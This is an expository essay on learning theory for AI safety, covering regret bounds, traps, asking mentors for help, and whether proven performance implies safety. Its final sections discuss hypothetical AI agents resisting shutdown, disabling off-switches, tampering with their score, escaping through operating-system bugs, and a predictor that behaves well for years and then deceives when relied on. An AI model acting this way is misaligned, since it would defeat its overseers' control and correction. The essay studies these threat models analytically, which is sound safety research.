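One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Listing the positions of the network's nonzero weights takes about log₂ W bits for each nonzero weight, so a network with few of them has a short description. The other half turns a program into a network by storing the program's bits in the pattern of nonzero weight positions.

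Engineers usually train networks with a penalty on large weights, so the theorem seems to connect ordinary training with Solomonoff's preference for short programs. Musat also derived an error bound that depends on the size of the weights, not the number of parameters. But the theorem is about the best possible network, and Musat stresses that it leaves out the training process. No training method can find that network in every case, because no algorithm can compute K. Even the time-limited version, Kᵗ, is hard to compute for many strings if one-way functions exist.

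The evidence about random networks doesn't directly carry over to looped ones either. Musat found that as looped networks with independent random weights grow in size, either practically none of them have small weights or practically none ever produce an output.

There is also no theorem that links a function's simplicity to its truth. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* argues that a function is simple or complex only relative to some way of describing it. The curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, yet by choosing α one can reproduce any pattern of labels on any number of suitably placed points. The compression bound is tighter for functions with shorter descriptions, but it holds for any code fixed in advance, even one that gives the shortest descriptions to the most convoluted functions, because only a few functions can have short descriptions in any code. To explain why networks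 succeed, one must also assume that the world's rules have short descriptions in the code that networks favour. This assumption is plausible, but it is most of what Kosoy's fourth step was supposed to establish.

Simpler solutions don't generalise better on every task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes experiments in which networks learned their own activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside each unit, for particular datasets. On some tasks, these networks generalised better than standard ones because they had found more complex solutions.

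### Functions built from small parts

Kosoy conjectures that the missing ingredient is compositionality, the way people understand complicated things as arrangements of simpler parts. She thinks some form of it may be common enough to apply almost everywhere and restrictive enough to make learning efficient.

The best-developed theory of this kind comes from Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) defines a function of d inputs as compositionally sparse if it is a combination of small functions, each with at most a fixed number of inputs, and the number of small functions grows no faster than a power of d. The paper proves that every efficiently computable function has this property. The proof represents a program's run as a circuit. Each step of the program looks at only a few symbols in memory, so each gate needs only a few inputs. Three are enough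 in the version given in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025).

Deep networks can use this structure. To approximate such a function of d inputs to accuracy ε, a network with one hidden layer may need about ε^(−d) parameters, while a deep network whose layers follow the function's parts needs only about d·ε^(−2). For ten inputs and an accuracy of 0.1, these counts are ten billion and one thousand, ignoring constant factors.

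The theorem is too general to identify the class Kosoy is looking for. The cipher AES with a secret key is efficiently computable, so it is compositionally sparse too, and if the cipher is secure, no efficient learner can predict its output. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge that compositional sparsity explains how a deep network can represent a function but doesn't imply that the network can learn it from examples. They list which compositions are learnable as an open question.

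For some smaller classes there are positive results. Suppose each of 1,000 inputs is +1 or −1 at random, and the target is the product of ten of them. Anyone who knows only nine of the ten can't do better than guess the product, so a learner that searches for correlations gets no hint until it tries the right group of ten, out of about 2.6 × 10^23 groups. Now change the target to

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

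This is a staircase function. The first input, x₁, is correlated with the target by itself, so the learner can find it in at most 1,000 tries. It can then test the product of x₁ with each remaining input to find x₂, and continue in the same way, using fewer than 10,000 tries in total. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Abbe and colleagues that a form of gradient descent learns staircase functions in polynomial time on networks designed for the purpose.

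Real problems may often have such steps, since easy words help a child learn harder ones, but nobody has shown how much of human knowledge has them. Researchers are still working out how to define composition formally. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) proposes a definition and tries it on strings of 128 symbols. Rajaraman and colleagues, who analysed how a curriculum helps with long computations, describe the theory of compositional generalisation as poorly understood.

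### Learning a model that is still incomplete

A learner that builds its model of the world one part at a time has an unfinished model for most of that time, so a theory of such learning has to define when an unfinished model is right. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) proposes a definition in which a hypothesis gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one. Its first example is a moving car. Physics and the car's design limit where the car can be a moment from now, but the driver decides among the remaining possibilities, and the learner may have no model of the driver.

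In each round the learner sees a situation x and names a set α of outcomes. Then it observes the actual outcome y. With h\*(x) for the set that the true hypothesis allows, the prediction is correct if

y ∈ α ⊆ h\*(x)

So leaving what happened out of the set is an overconfident mistake, and including anything the true hypothesis rules out is an underconfident one.

Kosoy proved that the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds follows one of only three patterns. Depending on the hypothesis class, it stays below a constant, grows roughly like √N, or grows in proportion to N. In the classical theory, where each hypothesis gives a single answer, the √N case doesn't occur.

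A variation on one of her examples shows where it comes from. A learner watches cars at many junctions and lists the possible turns as each car arrives. Drivers can turn left or right at every junction except one, where roadworks block the left turn, and the learner doesn't know which one that is. If it lists only "right" and the car goes left, it has made a mistake but has learned that this junction is open. If it lists both turns at the blocked junction, it has also made a mistake, but it learns nothing because the car turns right anyway.

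For 10,000 cars, a reasonable method is to list both turns for the first 100 cars at each junction, then list only "right" if all 100 turned right. The learner makes at most 100 underconfident mistakes, all at the blocked junction. It also makes at most 100 overconfident mistakes, because at most 100 junctions can have had 100 cars each, and each causes at most one such mistake, since a single left turn shows that the junction is open. The total is at most 200 mistakes, or 2%. For a million cars, with the first 1,000 cars at each junction used instead of the first 100, the limit is 2,000 mistakes, or 0.2%.

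No deterministic learner can do much better. An adversary can send right-turning cars to a junction until the learner lists only "right" for a car, make that car turn left, and then move on to the next junction. If the learner lists both turns 100 times at some junction, the adversary can make that junction the blocked one. Either way, with 100 junctions and 10,000 cars, the learner makes at least 99 mistakes.

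These guarantees cover learning part of a model, and they hold for any sequence of situations, so a shift in the data doesn't invalidate them. But Kosoy treats only the realizable case, and the theory counts mistakes without limiting computing time. When Kosoy announced the paper in June 2025, she mentioned unpublished results showing that her measure of a class's difficulty behaves well under certain ways of splitting the class into parts. But her attempts to get efficient compositional algorithms from the framework hadn't produced much, and she was more optimistic about other approaches.

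### The geometry of the weights

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which concerns how many weight settings are nearly as good as the best one. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε approaches zero. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. In a neural network, many settings produce the same function, so λ can be much smaller.

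A Bayesian learner averages over all settings of a model's weights, favoring those that fit the data better. Watanabe proved that, under certain conditions, its expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n after a large number n of examples. In an ordinary model, λ is half the number of parameters, so with a million parameters and a million examples the excess would be about 0.5. If λ were only 5,000, it would be 0.005. The theory can therefore explain how a model with a huge number of parameters may behave like a much smaller one.

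The formula gives an average for data from a fixed source, and computing the Bayesian average exactly is infeasible for a large network. Ordinary training instead follows a single path in small steps. A contributor to *the plan 2025 update*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls the theory "a good tutorial" for the more realistic case of such local learning. If a solution does nothing useful until all its parts are in place, a local learner can find it only by chance, even if many weight settings would implement it. The product of ten unknown inputs is one such problem, and the staircase makes it learnable by rewarding each part separately.

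### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues are confident that there will be a theory of deep learning, but they expect it to resemble physics more than classical learning theory. They call it learning mechanics and present five lines of evidence that it is emerging. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. Treating very large networks as infinitely wide or deep makes them easier to analyse. Some quantities, such as the average loss, follow simple laws. Theorists have begun to explain how training settings work. Different networks trained on different data behave similarly.

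One of the simple laws concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. For a single weight w with loss ½sw², the curvature is s, and a training step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηs)w. If s is greater than 2/η, each step moves w further from zero and training diverges. In experiments that used all the training data at every step, the sharpness of several kinds of network rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value. Later work explained why the sharpness stops rising there, and its predictions of how the weights move closely match experiments.

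The theory has also had a clear practical success in setting the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. In the standard set-up, the best rate shrinks as networks get wider, so engineers would have to search for it again at full size, which is expensive. Theorists wrote the rate as η₀·width^c and asked which exponents c keep training stable and non-trivial as the width goes to infinity. They found only two kinds of limit, one where the network's internal features stay frozen during training and one where they change. Most tasks require features to change, which determines the right scaling. With that scaling, the best η₀ for transformers trained on text was nearly the same at every width the experimenters tried, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

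This prediction about full-sized networks follows from mathematics and saves money. Few earlier theories of deep learning could offer that, but it still isn't a guarantee. Simon and colleagues note that the theory describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. They also write that the research they describe emphasises "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds".

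A mature learning mechanics might predict a model's average loss before training, whether a training run will become unstable, or which patterns in the data a network will learn first. Engineers could then investigate when a new model departs from these predictions. Even predicting average loss this way is some way off, since nobody can yet calculate from the data how fast the loss will fall as models grow. The theory could not certify that a model never makes a certain kind of error, and it could not predict how the model would perform on data from a new source unless it also described that source. If learning mechanics succeeds, it will support Kosoy's fourth step by finding simple regularities behind general learners, but it won't provide the bound in her fifth.

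### What changes when AI can prove theorems?

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues considered the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They thought AI was unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory on its own, and expected the breakthroughs to come from scientists working with AI. By the end of that year, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved the Unique Games Conjecture, so the difficulty of a proof is a much smaller obstacle than it was when Byrnes and Kosoy had their exchange.

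AI is already contributing to learning theory. Musat used language models extensively to find earlier work and construct proofs, and checked what they proposed. Poggio lists GPT-5 as a co-author of his 2025 paper on compositional sparsity.

If someone states the right conjecture about an efficient general learner, AI may well settle it quickly. This lowers the chance that a true guarantee exists but remains unproved for decades. It doesn't lower the chance that no efficient learner has such a guarantee, or that the class of problems has no short description.

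The conjectures that AI settled in 2026 had exact statements that specialists had agreed on years before, but nobody has written such a statement for human-level learning. AI can help to find one by proposing definitions, searching for counterexamples and training small networks on problems from each proposed class. These tests would quickly rule out a definition that is too broad, such as compositional sparsity, which fails on AES. They would not rule out one that is too narrow, such as the staircase functions, and a proof checker would still accept the theorem about it.

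Someone would then have to judge whether the problems of medicine or engineering belong to the class. A proof checker can't decide that, because it is a question about the world. AI can collect evidence by testing many more tasks than people could, but a strong guarantee is supposed to cover untested tasks too.

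## What becomes of a guarantee when the learner acts in the world?

The papaya buyer's choice of stall on Monday doesn't change what the stalls sell on Tuesday. When an agent drives a car, spends money or deletes files, though, its actions partly determine which situations it meets next. Regret bounds exist for such agents too, but the standard ones hold only in worlds where the agent can recover from every mistake.

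### Worlds without dead ends

Theorists usually model such a world as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1. For a cleaning robot, the state might be its location, its battery level and a list of dirty rooms. The robot sees the current state but doesn't know the probabilities, so it has to learn them by moving around. Its regret after T steps is the total reward the best policy would have collected minus the total the robot collected.

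How fast it can learn depends on the diameter D, a measure of how long it takes to get around. For each pair of states, take the policy that leads from one to the other in the fewest steps on average. The diameter is the largest of these averages. In 2010 Jaksch, Ortner and Auer gave an algorithm for S states and A actions whose regret is, with high probability and up to constant and logarithmic factors, at most

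D · S · √(AT)

The algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it acts as if the most favourable probabilities that still fit its data were true. The agent then either collects a high reward or gathers data that correct the assumption, and after a mistake it needs only about D steps to get back to a better state.

With 100 states, ten actions and a diameter D of 20, the formula gives about 6,300·√T. The average per step falls below one unit of reward only after 40 million steps, and below 0.01 only after 400 billion, so the bound is weak even for a small world. If the world contains a state that the agent can never leave, D is infinite and the bound is useless.

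### Traps

Suppose an agent has to press button A or button B at the start. In the first of two possible environments, A leads to a reward of 1 at every step and B to a reward of 0 forever. In the second, the effects are swapped. If the agent presses A with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. These add up to T, so the expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one of them. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because the agent finds out what a button does only by pressing it.

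*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that no regret bound can therefore hold for a class containing both environments, such as AIXI's class of all computable environments. An agent could start with a prior belief that A is probably the good button, but then any guarantee holds only on average over that prior. If the environments may contain traps, even approximating the policy that is best on average is NP-hard, including for a small number of environments without any randomness.

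Most of the literature avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes, either by requiring a finite diameter or by resetting the agent to its starting state at regular intervals. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a less obvious way to avoid it, which is to compare the agent only with the best that could be done from its current state. After a mistake that leaves all its remaining actions equally bad, the agent then has no further regret. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, observes that algorithms with low regret in this sense, over general enough classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in surgery or on a spacecraft.

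### The password game

Even without traps, the formula of Jaksch and colleagues is of little use in a realistic world, where the number of states, S, is astronomical. Such a world may still have a short description, but Kosoy constructed a game to show that the length of that description cannot replace S in the formula.

An agent enters an n-bit password into a terminal, one bit at a time. After the last bit, the terminal unlocks if the password is right and clears the entry if it isn't. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step at which the terminal is unlocked, and otherwise nothing. The agent can always start again, so there are no traps. An agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in fewer than 2n steps, and the n bits of the password plus a few fixed rules describe the game completely.

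An agent that doesn't know the n-bit password has to guess. In 2^n steps it can complete at most 2^n/n attempts, so if the password is random, the agent unlocks the terminal with probability at most 1/n. The best policy would have collected a reward at nearly every step, so the agent's regret at time T = 2^n is nearly T. Any proposed bound that multiplies fixed powers of the diameter and the description length by T^0.5, or even by T^0.99, is smaller than this regret for large enough n, and is therefore false. With a 40-bit password, the diameter is below 80, but finding the password takes about 2 × 10^13 steps on average.

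Unlike in codebreaking, where the data were sufficient but the computation took too long, the agent here lacks information that no amount of computation can supply. A person couldn't guess a 40-bit password either. The problem is that the learner is being compared with a policy that already knows the answer. A more useful bound would need a less demanding comparison, or a class of environments that provide hints along the way, as the staircase functions do.

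### Worlds larger than the agent

All of these bounds assume realizability, here meaning that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, regard this assumption as unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because an exact description of the agent's surroundings would need an astronomical number of states and the world is computationally far more complex than any agent within it.

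Other agents make realizability fail even in very small worlds. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly play a simple game, and each assumes that the other repeats some fixed cycle of moves. To do well against every possible cycle, Alice has to work out which one Bob is using and exploit it, but a strategy that does this isn't a fixed cycle. If Bob reasons the same way, both are wrong about each other. They could add such learning strategies to their hypotheses, but a strategy that does well against the larger class may again lie outside it. Finding a general and natural class that contains its own learner is called the grain of truth problem, which *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes as open. One partial solution gives every agent access to a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that can answer questions about agents that use it. *The Learning-Theoretic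 Agenda* objects that all the agents must use the same oracle, as if someone had coordinated their designs.

In prediction, the usual remedy is to compare the learner with the best rule in a class, as Hedge does, without assuming that any rule is right. This works much less well for agents. For an agent that sees only the results of its own actions, bounds such as Exp3's grow with the square root of the number of policies. With 2^1000 policies, the square root is 2^500, which is still far too large to be practical. The problem is worse still if the agent's surroundings can react to it. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of decision processes in which regret against the best policy in hindsight is exponential in the length of an episode.

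### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed, keeps the assumption that some hypothesis is true but allows hypotheses to be incomplete. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over the outcomes of each action. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of distributions, and any of them may apply on any given occasion. An example in Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) is an urn for which one knows only that the probability of drawing a red ball lies between two limits. The value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. (The full theory also attaches an offset term to each distribution, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains, but Kosoy and her co-authors proved their regret bounds for plain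 sets.)

Say a self-driving car chooses each morning between a town road and a motorway. The true hypothesis is that the car arrives on time with a probability of 70–80% by the town road and 50–95% by the motorway, depending on what other drivers do. The worst-case values are 0.70 and 0.50, so the best value the car can count on is 0.70. Its regret over T days is

Regret(T) = 0.70·T − expected number of punctual arrivals

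The car isn't given the four percentages and has to learn enough about them to get close to 0.70. The other drivers may change their habits every day, even in response to the car, as long as the probabilities stay within the limits. No hypothesis has to describe how the drivers make decisions, so the world can be far more complicated than the car's model of it.

A car that never leaves the town road has no regret by this formula, even if the motorway would get it there on time on 95% of days. But several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose the class also contains the hypothesis that the motorway gets the car there on time at least 90% of the time, and the other drivers' behaviour fits it. A learner with low regret for every true hypothesis must then get close to 0.90. Appel and Kosoy use this argument to show that such a learner exploits a friendly environment. It does so only to the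 extent that its hypotheses can express what makes the environment friendly.

Kosoy proved in 2024 that regret over T rounds can grow as slowly as √T for a large class of such problems with linear hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy then studied decision processes in which an adversary picks each transition from a set that the learner doesn't know. For S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, they proved a regret bound of about H·√(S³AT), which improves on the T^(2/3) growth of the best earlier bound. They didn't provide an efficient algorithm.

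Kosoy and Pathak found one in October 2026 for a special case. Actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. An adversary chooses whatever the equations leave undetermined. The learner keeps a region of action and average-outcome pairs that it considers possible. It picks the action with the best worst case in this region, repeats it for a while and averages the outcomes. If the result lies inside the region, the reward was about as high as the learner expected. If it lies outside, the learner enlarges the region to include it. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only a logarithmic number of enlargements.

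Suppose the learner always repeats an action n times. Blocks that end in an enlargement add at most about n·log n to the regret, and noise in the averages adds about T/√n over all the other blocks. Setting n to T^(2/3) balances the two, so the regret grows like T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak proved this version mostly themselves. They then gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, which improved the rate to √T. The improved learner ends a block as soon as the average is far enough outside the region, instead of waiting for n repetitions. Over a million rounds, this reduces the regret from roughly 10,000 to 1,000, again ignoring the other factors.

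Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes fill a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, the learner's task becomes NP-hard, because finding the best action is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. The same happens if the actions fill a shape with many flat faces. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which an agent that knows the hypothesis can easily find the best action, but learning is still hard. Byrnes had doubted that regret bounds could apply to a learner that discovers new concepts. This bound doesn't apply to such a learner, because the designers fix in advance the coordinates in which every hypothesis is a set of linear equations.

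These results also don't cover traps. In the car example, the car can get the value of 0.70 every morning, whatever it did the day before, and Appel and Kosoy's decision processes restart with each episode.

### Asking someone who knows the traps

Kosoy argues that an agent needs prior knowledge to avoid traps, and that people have this knowledge for any task they can already do. Much of it is hard to write down, so she lets the agent hand a decision to an advisor at any step and watch what the advisor does.

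Her theorem assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and that, in every state, it has a probability greater than some ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. The advisor may otherwise be quite bad, so an agent that always delegated could do poorly. The agent starts with N hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which is true. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before acting, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor avoids all traps. If not, the agent delegates and updates its beliefs. In the two-button example, it delegates once, sees the advisor press A, and rules out the environment in which A is the trap.

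For an agent that plans about m steps ahead, the average regret per step shrinks like m^(−1/4), and the number of delegations grows only like m^(1/4). If m is 100 million, these powers are 0.01 and 100. Regret is measured against the best policy, so in the long run the agent can do much better than its advisor. But both bounds also contain a factor of N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, and even if all the other factors were 1, m would have to exceed 10^12 before the regret bound became informative.

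The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) can consider all computable world models rather than a finite list. The mentor's policy need only belong to a countable set that the agent considers. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%, and finds the policy with the best worst-case result among them. It defers to the mentor if its guess at the mentor's policy looks sufficiently better than its own policy, or if every policy has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring tends to zero.

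They also prove a safety theorem that doesn't require anyone to define what is unsafe. Let E be any event that has never happened, within broad limits on how hard it is to compute whether it has. Then

P(the agent ever causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − β)/(c·w)

where w is the initial weight of the true world model. The proof uses a rival model that is identical to the true one, except that all rewards stop forever once E happens, and c is the weight of this rival relative to the truth. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can tell the two apart, so the agent can't dismiss the rival. If β is high enough, the rival stays among the models that the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks.

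Because no evidence can dismiss the rival, the theorem also requires extreme pessimism. If weights depend on program length, as in Solomonoff induction, and it takes 100 extra bits to describe E, then c is about 10^(−30). Cohen and Hutter suggest that letting the mentor act first for a while would raise w, but it wouldn't change c. Even with w close to 1, 1 − β has to be below 10^(−32) to keep the risk under 1%. Such an agent takes an enormous number of imaginary disasters seriously, and the theorem doesn't limit how long it will keep asking its mentor. The computation is also intractable. The theorem also covers welcome unprecedented events, such as a new kind of medicine, so the agent would probably leave the decisive step to its mentor.

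### How often does the agent have to ask?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives explicit rates. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities across rounds. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. So that the agent can apply those answers to other inputs, the paper assumes "local generalization", which means that copying what the mentor did for a similar input adds a risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

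This assumption isn't enough by itself. Let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, set L to 1, and divide the range into 100,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other has an average risk of 2.5 in a million, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict it in the next. Over 100 million rounds, an agent that asks 10,000 questions has to guess in at least 90,000 sections. It takes the risky action about 45 million times, so its chance of survival is around e^(−112), while the mentor always survives. Plaut and colleagues prove that the same happens to any agent that asks in a vanishing fraction of rounds, if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated.

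So the guarantee also requires that the mentor's policy belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. The agent runs a version of Hedge on the policies in this class and asks the mentor questions at random times to collect data for the algorithm. It also asks whenever it has not seen the mentor take the proposed action in a similar situation. Hedge keeps mistakes rare, and the additional questions limit the harm from each mistake. As the number of rounds grows, both the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks and its total risk beyond the mentor's tend to zero.

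Plaut and colleagues extended this in 2025 to decision processes with irreversible actions. They compare the agent with a mentor that starts from the same state and goes its own way, so an agent that falls into a trap pays for it at every later step. The mentor need not be perfect, but the theorem ensures only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can surpass its advisor. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, both the regret and the number of questions are at most

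T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension, the fraction of steps with a question falls to 1% after about 100 million steps. With ten dimensions, this takes 10^44 steps.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has nobody to ask but can choose to do nothing, for a reward of zero. The agent tries acting only in situations within a fixed distance of what it knows, and always does nothing farther out. The distance is set larger for longer runs. Within that range, the agent gradually learns where acting goes badly and stops acting there. Its regret grows more slowly than T if the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but no agent can achieve this if every situation is far from familiar ones. Here too, the bound gets exponentially worse with the number of dimensions.

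### An agent on the open internet

An agent with a browser and a credit card can send an email, publish a secret or wipe a database, and it can't undo any of these, so it faces traps. It also faces nonrealizability, because it deals with people and with other agents, some of which may run on the same model as itself. The known theorems handle these two problems separately. Kosoy and Pathak's learner is efficient and doesn't need a complete model of the world, but its guarantee assumes that its actions have no lasting effects. The theorems about advisors and mentors allow lasting effects, but Kosoy, like Cohen and Hutter, assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need a model of the environment, but it needs a known class that contains the mentor's policy, and it requires a lot of computation.

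The number of dimensions, n, is an even bigger problem. A web page and the history of a task would take thousands of numbers to describe. With n = 1,000, the formula still allows the agent to ask a question at 98% of steps after 10^20 steps. Real situations may vary in far fewer ways than their descriptions suggest, which would make n smaller, but nobody has shown how small it is for such an agent.

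The agent also has to notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that unfamiliar situations are unavoidable, because the world keeps changing and training data leave some questions open. If a robot has learned to make coffee on an uncluttered table and one day a vase is in the way, nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Plaut and colleagues' theorem assumes that the agent can measure exactly how far a new situation is from earlier ones, an assumption Plaut calls unrealistic.

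Experiments support this. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin always placed at the right-hand end of the level, and succeeded about 95% of the time by the end of training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. Plaut and his collaborators then allowed agents to call for help and tested several ways of deciding when. The two best methods were to call when the agent gave even its preferred action a low probability, and to call at random, with a fixed probability at every step. The more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than random calling. Random calling worked because running to the wall does no harm in this game, so an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin.

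Language models seem somewhat better at recognising risk. Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as web browsers, and told them to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Some of the gain may come from mentioning safety at all, since the experiment had no comparison prompt that mentioned safety without the option to quit. Another language model assigned the scores, which are averages over simulated tasks where mistakes have no lasting consequences.

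## Would a proof of good performance also be a proof of safety?

Suppose someone overcame these obstacles and proved a regret bound for an agent that is as capable as a person and free to act on the internet. Kosoy's plan is to choose the objective, the function that computes the agent's score, so that only a safe agent can score well. The argument runs like this:

1. The objective gives a very low score to any run in which the agent seizes control, for instance by disabling its off-switch.
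2. The learner provably scores almost as well as the best policy can.
3. So the learner almost never seizes control.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the best policy averages 0.99, and a theorem guarantees the learner an average of at least 0.98. Also suppose that any run in which the agent disables its off-switch scores 0. If the agent does this with probability p, its average score can't exceed 1 − p, so p is at most 2%.

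That is far too high for a disaster, and a harsher penalty does little to lower it, because regret bounds normally grow in proportion to the range of possible scores. If such a run scored −999 instead of 0, an average of 0.98 would imply that p is at most 0.002%, but the bound would no longer guarantee that average. The range would be 1,000 times as wide, so the permitted shortfall would rise from 0.01 to 10, and the limit on p would be about 1%. If average regret shrinks like 1/√T, lowering that limit to about one in 10,000 takes 10,000 times as much experience.

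The first step assumes that the objective accounts for every way of seizing control, including tampering with the score itself. The second needs all the assumptions of the regret bound, and the regret has to include the lasting loss from falling into a trap. The theorem also covers only the outputs it models. Kosoy's bounds would apply to what the agent sends through its intended output channel, so they would not cover an agent that escaped through a bug in the operating system. She has suggested closing off other channels with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

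### An objective made of predictions

In 2021 Kosoy sketched a design that doesn't require anyone to define "seizing control". An AI shares a keyboard with a user working on a hard task. At each step, the AI either types or lets her type. She regularly reports her estimated chances of succeeding or failing within the next hour, day or month. Kosoy's "Hippocratic principle" requires that the AI not make failure more likely than if the user worked alone.

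The AI learns to predict what the user would do next and how she would later judge the results. It then draws, say, five courses of action from its prediction of what she might do, and takes the one it expects her to rate highest in hindsight. If her own behaviour has at most a 1% chance of leading to an irreversible disaster in the next hour, the chance that at least one of the five would do so is at most 5%. This limit holds even if the AI misjudges which of them is best. The AI takes over only when the expected benefit outweighs the added risk.

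Byrnes accepted that this system would be safe if its predictions were accurate and it had no unintended output channels. He doubted that anyone could guarantee accurate predictions without first solving the rest of the safety problem.

### Lemma 1

If the user is doing original research, the AI can't predict how her next idea will turn out unless it has already had the idea and worked through the consequences. Byrnes thought this would require actively exploring ideas, as in his entropy example, and therefore "RL-on-thoughts", his term for reinforcement learning in which the rewarded actions are thoughts. Such a learner makes plans, and if it plans to understand a subject better, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

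A learner of this kind probably won't do well on its objective unless it is trying to. Byrnes concluded that either nobody will ever prove a performance guarantee for a human-level learner, or the proof will apply only to learners with special features that keep their goals in line with the objective. If learners of some type fail without a certain safeguard, no theorem can show that all learners of that type succeed, so the proof has to introduce the safeguard and show that it works. He imagined a long subsection of the proof headed "Lemma 1: This learning algorithm will be aligned". Anyone who had proved that lemma would already have solved the alignment problem, and the performance bound would be irrelevant.

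Kosoy replied that she didn't understand what Lemma 1 could be other than a performance guarantee, which would make the argument circular. Byrnes answered with a definition of alignment based on the learner's internals. If a learner builds a model of the world, marks some things in the model as goals, and plans to achieve them, it is aligned when the marked things match the objective and continue to match it as the model improves. He granted that this might be equivalent to a claim about long-run performance, but equivalent statements can have very different proofs. A proof could start from what the goals refer to and whether they stay stable, and get good performance as a corollary, or start from performance and get alignment as a corollary. Byrnes expected only the first kind to succeed, because he thought alignment was hard enough that the learner would need features designed for it.

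Kosoy then sketched how subgoals could arise without such a lemma. A traveller planning a journey chooses a city, then a route, then each turn, and the higher-level choices change more slowly. Everything the traveller does to reach the station counts as a single action in the larger plan. In a world with this structure, a subgoal is just an action at a higher level, and she hoped that a learner could learn and control such a world efficiently. She saw no need for a lemma about aligned goals in a proof of this.

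Neither of them had a proof, so the exchange doesn't settle which kind is possible. Byrnes objects to the second step of the original argument, which leaves the third intact. If the objective is right and the bound is tight enough, the learner is safe whatever its internal goals, because one that behaved well for years and then seized control would violate the bound. Byrnes goes too far in calling the bound unnecessary once Lemma 1 is available, since a learner with the right goals can still cause a disaster through ignorance.

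Solomonoff's predictor shows that a performance proof doesn't always need a Lemma 1. Its hypotheses include programs that simulate agents with goals of their own. One of these programs might predict perfectly for years, then make a single false prediction just when someone relies on it. The error bound still holds, because its proof doesn't depend on the simulated agents' goals. But the bound counts the false prediction as one error however much harm it causes, so this performance guarantee doesn't imply safety. The example also doesn't refute Byrnes's claim about efficient learners, because Solomonoff's learner considers every program at once and never has to select which ones to consider.

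### What the objective leaves out

The first step fails if the objective doesn't capture what its designers want. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that this is inevitable, and that training wouldn't fully achieve even a perfectly stated objective. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

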